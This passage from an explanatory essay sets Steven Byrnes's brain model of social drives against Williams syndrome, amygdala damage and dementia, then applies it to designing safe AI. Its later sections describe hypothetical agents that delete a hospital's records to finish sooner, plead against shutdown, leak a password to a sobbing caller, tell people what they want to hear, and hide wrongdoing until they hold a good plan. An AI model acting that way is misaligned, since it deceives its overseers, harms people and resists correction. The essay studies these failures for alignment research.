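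People with Williams syndrome don't show that symmetry. *The social phenotype of Williams syndrome* lists an unusual bias towards positive emotion and diminished sensitivity to fear. A single multiplier can't strengthen one reaction and weaken the other. A friend sign that stays positive for everyone might make people with the syndrome kinder to strangers, but it wouldn't explain their lack of caution.

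Byrnes thinks there is also a separate drive to think about and interact with other people, and he doesn't claim that this circuit explains all social behaviour. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches a possible circuit for fear of strangers. In that sketch, the innate detectors signal that an adult is near, which scares a child unless learned predictors predict safety. After a stranger plays nicely with the child for a while, the predictors learn to predict safety next time.

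A weak default fear would fit Williams syndrome well, because it could leave the fear of spiders or heights intact. Together with a stronger drive for company, it would explain both low social fear and high social reward, but that requires at least two changes outside the circuit for sympathy.

Amygdala damage is harder for the model to explain. Byrnes thinks many learned predictors are in or near the amygdala. If the ones that signal safety are there, monkeys that lose the amygdala soon after birth should stay afraid of each other, and they do. But S.M. should then have become afraid of everyone when she lost hers, and the opposite happened. Byrnes offers the model mainly as an exercise and doesn't feel strongly that it describes humans.

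### Brain damage as a test of the circuit

Byrnes guesses that the predictor that detects other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal cortex, cingulate or insula, and that another predictor, in the amygdala, raises arousal when a person notices something important. These guesses fit the evidence from frontotemporal dementia better than the evidence from S.M.

He thinks the predictor that detects feelings also helps with planning, by estimating how a future event would feel. Damage to it should therefore make people care less about both others' pain and their own future pain. People with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia showed this pattern in the experiment by Phan and colleagues, but the pattern has other possible explanations, and the disease damages much else in the brain.

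If S.M. lost the predictor that raises arousal, her concern for others should have weakened, but it seems intact. Byrnes could reply that other parts of the brain also raise arousal, which is plausible but makes the amygdala's role in the model hard to test.

The South African women with basolateral amygdala damage are hard to fit to the model for another reason. They favoured people close to them when sharing money, but not in the grip test. If their reward function puts a lower value on a stranger's pleasure, it should do so in both tests. If the unpublished grip results hold up, the formula needs at least one more term for how people weigh their own interests against someone else's.

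### What would count against the model

Byrnes calls the basic problem, the innate detectors, and the learned predictors "rock-solid", but describes his account of the specific social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the neurons for the social attention reflex or the friend-or-enemy setting are, but guesses that both are in the hypothalamus.

The overall circuit has stayed much the same since the earlier version, but the details are still changing. Until April 2026 he described the reflex as a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, and in May he rewrote the steps on attention and learning because they contained errors.

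It is also unclear what behaviour could refute the model. Byrnes thinks nobody can treat a person as a friend and an enemy at the same instant. One reader proposed testing this by recording the muscles people use to smile and frown while they think about a rival's good and bad qualities. Byrnes, who is sceptical of nearly all such psychology experiments, replied that he could probably explain either result, since two reactions might alternate too quickly to separate. But if either result is compatible with the model, neither supports it much.

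Byrnes would rather look for the circuit in the brain, by finding an innate face detector and then testing, one at a time, the groups of neurons it connects to. Researchers could start with rats, which free trapped companions, but only when they feel friendly towards them. He points out that this doesn't show that rats read each other's feelings, because they might free a companion if they find its happy squeak rewarding to hear. If researchers silenced every group that such detectors connect to and the animals still responded normally to their companions' feelings, that would be strong evidence against the model.

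A simpler test would compare how people react to a friend's good and bad news. If low arousal causes callousness, callous people should have weaker reactions to both. If they are unmoved by a friend's misery but as delighted as anyone else by his success, low arousal can't be the reason.

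## How a slightly wrong set of social drives could fail in an artificial agent

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a team has built an AI that learns the way the brain does, and that the team asks him what reward function to write. He suggests starting from the drives that make people kind, since many people end up caring about others.

The disorders give some idea of what might happen if the team got one of those drives slightly wrong. Most of the parallels are loose, though, and some of the worst failures Byrnes describes don't resemble any human condition.

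### Borrowing drives from people

The imagined agent learns a model of the world, predicts the results of its actions, and comes to want whatever the reward function scores highly. Byrnes expects that without social drives it would be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats to raise its score. Programmers could therefore add versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which would make other people's happiness and their good opinion of the agent rewarding to it.

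He doesn't want to copy human nature wholesale, because it includes bloodlust and status-seeking. One option is to make the agent treat everyone as a friend, so that it never enjoys an enemy's suffering. But an agent that never felt spite might misread people who do, because in his model, people recognise a feeling in someone else by briefly using their own concept of it.

The programmers would also have to connect the reward to one of the agent's own concepts, such as sadness. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent learn from videos of people, then searching inside the agent for the right concept and labelling it. If the programmers labelled the concept of crying by mistake, the agent would ignore anyone who was miserable but not crying.

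### Why language models are different

Current language models instead get most of their abilities by imitating human writing. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text written by people, then learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as writing code that passes a test. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gains from training.

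On this view, a language model's kindness comes mainly from the people it imitates, and reinforcement learning gradually weakens it. Byrnes cites Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which behaved badly but in a recognisably human way, and which he says was trained without reinforcement learning. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) warns that agents that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search would tend to be callous, but mostly exempts current language models.

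However, the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. One reader replied that information about which pastry a bakery is famous for has no bearing on a model's safety, whereas a small change to the model's goals could matter enormously. Byrnes broadly agreed. He also thinks even the comparatively small contribution of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious misbehaviour.

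It is also uncertain whether anyone will build the kind of agent he has in mind. Asterisk points out that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, we won't learn much about AI safety from his model of the brain.

### Five faults and their nearest human conditions

The AI researcher Cameron Berg has also used research on psychopathy to suggest how to design safer AI. He and Byrnes compare an agent that is indifferent to people with a psychopath or sociopath. Byrnes also compares an agent's errors in detecting people with the ways healthy people misjudge who deserves sympathy. The other three parallels in the table are inferences from the evidence on the disorders, not claims by Berg or Byrnes.

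| Faulty part | Resulting behaviour | Nearest human condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' distress carries no cost | Harms people whenever it pays | Psychopathy | Berg, Byrnes |
| Approach lacks caution | Helps anyone who asks, so is easy to exploit | Williams syndrome, S.M.'s amygdala damage | Inference |
| Others' interests are weighed without regard to context | Is too generous in one situation and too selfish in another | Basolateral amygdala damage | Inference |
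| Detector of people is too narrow or too wide | Ignores some people, or sacrifices their interests for objects | Dehumanisation and anthropomorphism in healthy people | Byrnes |
| Drives fade after learning | Knows the rules but stops following them | Frontotemporal dementia | Inference |

**Indifference to distress.** An indifferent agent could harm people without being hostile. Suppose it could finish a job a day sooner by deleting a hospital's records. If the patients' distress doesn't reduce its reward, it has no reason not to delete them. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes callousness to low arousal, which he says would leave most other drives, such as hunger, at normal strength. An agent with the same fault would likewise pursue its other goals just as hard.

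He also suggests that sociopaths lose nothing by playing on people's pity, because they barely care what others think of them. An agent with the same indifference might plead with an engineer not to switch it off. The engineer couldn't take the plea as evidence that the agent was suffering or cared about her.

**No caution.** A caller sobs that she will lose her job unless the agent sends her a colleague's password. An agent that finds helping rewarding but isn't wary of anyone might send it. *Social drives 1* notes that if you care about someone's wellbeing, they can manipulate you through the emotions they display. People with Williams syndrome and S.M. are vulnerable to exploitation too, although they approach strangers for different reasons.

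Perhaps reasoning could make the agent cautious. Byrnes thinks an agent without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it would care about their victims and could work out how to protect them. S.M.'s case suggests reasoning alone may not be enough, since she can describe a danger correctly and still walk towards it. But her brain may have lost whatever turns that knowledge into action, and an agent that gave predicted losses their proper weight wouldn't have this problem.

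An agent's social drives could fail to take context into account. The South African women treated generous and selfish partners alike, and they favoured people close to them in one test of generosity but not in another. An agent with a similar fault might give an upset customer a refund out of money meant for other customers. It might also pass a test of generosity and then behave selfishly in a situation its designers considered equivalent.

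This parallel is weak because researchers still disagree about what is wrong with the women's decisions. But the underlying problem can occur without brain damage. *Social drives 1* points out that ordinary sympathy can lead someone to help one person at another's expense, or to make a person feel better now but leave them worse off later.

Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and similar cues. These detectors lead nearly everyone to care about their family and not about bacteria, but people differ over whether to care about flies. An agent whose detector was too narrow could be as indifferent to people as we are to bacteria. One whose detector was too wide might spend money on the welfare of teddy bears instead of on humans.

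The detector could also work only in some settings. If it responded only to faces and voices, the agent might not recognize someone who contacted it by text as a person. People usually learn to sympathize with someone who writes them a letter, but an agent might not.

Even a good detector can fail if the agent has a reason to avoid triggering it. Just as people look away from suffering, an agent might learn to plan in terms of "units" or "cases" because thinking about people lowered its reward.

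Suppose developers reward an agent for kindness during training and then remove the reward. In Byrnes's model, a brain-like agent never stops learning, so it would gradually unlearn its desire to be kind. It could still explain why stealing is wrong, as many patients with frontotemporal dementia can, so its answers to moral questions would be a poor guide to how it would behave.

The mechanism differs from that of a brain injury because nothing in the agent has been destroyed. Its good habits might last for a while, as they often do in people who suffer prefrontal injuries as adults.

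Keeping the reward in place is also risky. Suppose it depends on a program that labels actions honest or dishonest. As the agent invents new technology, it will meet situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If the programmers instead stop updating the agent's reactions, the old reactions may lose their meaning as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unappealing but leans towards continuing to update, partly because human values already develop that way.

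### Berg's lessons from psychopathy

Berg's first proposal builds on the finding that prisoners with psychopathy take another's perspective less automatically. He wants an agent to predict how each action it considers would affect other people, using a model of what people generally value and, where possible, what the person affected values. These predictions should influence its choice, and the agent should be unable to skip this step.

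For example, an agent might be about to tell a man that his idea is stupid. It predicts that this would upset him, gives that outcome a low value and says something else, as most people do without trying.

Making the prediction compulsory would prevent an agent from harming people just because it hadn't thought about them, but it wouldn't make the agent care. A con man predicts his victim's feelings very well, and an agent that always predicted distress but gave it a weight of zero would behave no better than one that never thought about it. In Berg's example, good behavior depends mainly on the low value assigned to upsetting someone, and the hard part is getting that value right.

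He also proposes that agents must be able to learn from punishment as well as reward, unlike many people with psychopathy. He expects future agents with many goals to develop partly separate systems for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, as he thinks brains have. Developers might neglect the avoidance system because punishment seems cruel, because that system is harder to build, or because it is easier to specify what an agent should do than everything it shouldn't.

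Berg acknowledges that it is unclear how much this applies to ordinary reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning agents receive a single reward, positive or negative, and learn from losses in the same way as from gains. They don't have the asymmetry seen in psychopathy unless someone builds it in.

Byrnes also objected, in reply to Berg, that people with psychopathy may be perfectly able to learn from unpleasant outcomes but find fewer outcomes unpleasant. If so, an agent could learn flawlessly from punishment and still lack any concern for others. It might even be more dangerous, because it would learn to avoid getting caught. In his 2026 analysis, Byrnes warns that a callous agent with a strong aversion to being caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

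### Sympathy without approval, and approval without honesty

Sympathy could lead an agent to override people's choices. Sympathy Reward depends on how people seem to feel, not on what they have asked for. Byrnes expects that an agent with no other social drive would pursue human pleasure as ruthlessly as any other goal, for example by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might even replace people with whatever arrangement of matter felt the most pleasure.

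*Social drives 1* argues that ordinary people feel a weak version of this pull. If a perfect antidepressant existed, someone might be tempted to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks people mostly resist because of Approval Reward, which makes them proud to follow norms and respect other people's wishes.

His own suggestion about autism casts some doubt on this, because autistic people with typical compassion but less desire for approval aren't known for forcing happiness on others. Perhaps their desire for approval is still strong enough to restrain them, or perhaps people have other reasons to respect each other's choices. If they do, programmers would need to find out what those reasons are before relying on approval.

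Approval Reward has dangers of its own. An agent that wants people to be pleased with its answers straight away will tell them what they want to hear, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run might try to control what they think. Either agent may also learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. If its developers ask for a plan to keep future AIs safe, for example, it could win some experts' approval with a bad one. Experts already disagree about such plans, so some of them must find a bad plan convincing.

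Human honesty may also depend on having at least a small chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A much more intelligent agent might devise lies that nobody could detect, so shame might not restrain it.

*Social drives 2* gives some reason for optimism. People often feel bad about breaking a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, just as someone can feel anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. They can also want to live up to the standards of an imaginary audience, such as a cartoon character, and an agent would gain nothing by brainwashing one. But Byrnes is confident only that the feeling of being watched works in the short term. He thinks some forms of pride could survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the agent develops them in the right way.

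Byrnes distinguishes two ways that pride can develop, using the example of a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur either because his friends admire connoisseurs or because he loves wine. He would rather an agent came to value honesty in the second way. It would start with a strong dislike of being confused, enjoy working things out, and come to take pride in explaining the truth even to people who didn't want to hear it. He calls this his favourite plan, but he also hates it and expects it to fail.

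Even if an agent had both drives, its programmers would have to get the balance right, and nobody knows whether there is a safe range for the strength of sympathy, or how wide it is. Byrnes argues that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. That doesn't follow, because sympathy strong enough to protect people from neglect might already override their choices.

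### How search magnifies small errors

A drive that works well enough in a person could fail in an agent that considers far more options. Suppose a fifth of an agent's possible plans for a task would harm someone, and sympathy leads it to reject 98% of those. The harmful plans it fails to reject would make up 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%, of all its possible plans.

| Plans considered | Harmful plans expected | Missed plans expected | Chance of at least one miss |
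|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | Almost 100% |

If harmful plans were no better at achieving the agent's goal, the extra misses wouldn't matter much. Only about 0.5% of the plans that get past the detector are harmful (0.004 out of 0.804), so the best one would also be harmful about 0.5% of the time, however many plans the agent considered.

But harmful plans often work better. Stealing money, for example, is quicker than earning it. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless plans follow bell curves of the same width, but the average harmful plan scores two standard deviations higher. If the agent chooses the highest-scoring plan that gets past the detector, it picks a harmful one about 3% of the time when it considers 10 plans and about 73% of the time when it considers 10,000. The share rises because the best of 10,000 plans usually has an extremely high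 score, and few harmless plans score that high.

Searching more plans can cancel the benefit of a better detector. Cutting the miss rate to 0.2% would reduce the expected misses among 10,000 plans from 40 to 4, but an agent that considered 100,000 plans would again have 40 expected misses.

Byrnes worries about a similar problem, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If a rule prevents an agent from doing what it most wants, the agent may choose the closest alternative that the rule doesn't cover. An agent that wanted everyone to feel constant pleasure, but also wanted to follow social norms, might gradually shift the norms until they allowed this.

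One reply is that an agent that truly cared about norms would notice what it was doing and stop. This is like checking its plan a second time before acting, which would help a lot if the second check caught different mistakes from the first, but very little if both relied on the same faulty idea of harm.

### Limits of the comparison

People's bodies and societies limit the harm they can do. Someone with psychopathy needs sleep, can be in only one place at a time and may go to prison. Toddlers are often aggressive but rarely do much damage, and the psychologist Paul Bloom has remarked that a two-year-old with an adult's strength would be terrifying. An artificial agent with the same fault as a person could do far more harm if it worked faster, ran as many copies at once or had more power than anyone who might stop it. On the other hand, developers can test an agent thousands of times, inspect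 its workings and change its reward function, which they could not do with a prisoner.

The conditions also cover very few of the ways a set of drives could go wrong. If a reward function had 20 settings and each could be too low, right or too high, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations. Every human condition starts from much the same evolved brain, and a person has to survive with the condition long enough for someone to describe it. Programmers could give an agent a drive that no human has ever had, or leave out one that every human has. We can infer little about such an agent from the fact that S.M. is warm without being cautious.

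*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives needn't resemble ours, provided that it behaves safely in every situation it actually meets where it could do something dangerous. If that's right, a wider range of motives would be acceptable, but an agent could still find a harmful option that its motives fail to rule out.

Calling an AI psychopathic could mislead people about what to look for. People with psychopathy are often impulsive and learn poorly from punishment, and some enjoy cruelty. The callous agent that Byrnes fears would be patient, learn quickly and take no pleasure in hurting anyone, so a test based on human psychopathy might pass it as safe. The same test could wrongly flag a language model that was imitating a cruel character from a novel but had no lasting goal of harming people.

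The label may also wrongly imply that something in the agent is broken. Byrnes objected to Berg's talk of "deficits" because people with psychopathy may just have unusual settings on dials that everyone has. Similarly, engineers might find no malfunction in an indifferent agent, because it could be doing exactly what its reward function encourages.
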